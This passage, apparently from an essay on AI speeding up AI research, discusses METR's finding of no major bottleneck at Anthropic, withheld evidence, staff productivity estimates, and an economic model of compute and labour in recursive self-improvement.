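METR found no significant bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. This is the most direct evidence so far against a severe bottleneck in AI research, but outsiders cannot check it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and thezvi reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

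In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of details on the grounds that they were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Some parts of the work therefore still lagged, even if they did not stop progress from accelerating.

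Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast. This gap does not necessarily indicate a bottleneck. If labour and computing power combine multiplicatively, with an exponent of 0.4 on labour, a 12-fold gain in labour speeds up software research 2.7-fold, close to the 2.8-fold increase calculated above. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high, in which case the gap is even smaller.

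The trend in these estimates may be more informative than their level. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half as large a gain. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, their productivity doubled. By the calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a doubling is enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the new model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5 and if total research effort also doubled. The second condition probably fails, because research also needs chips for experiments.

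Companies could test how much the shortage of chips matters without publishing their methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the shortage of chips would soon limit how much additional AI researchers could contribute.
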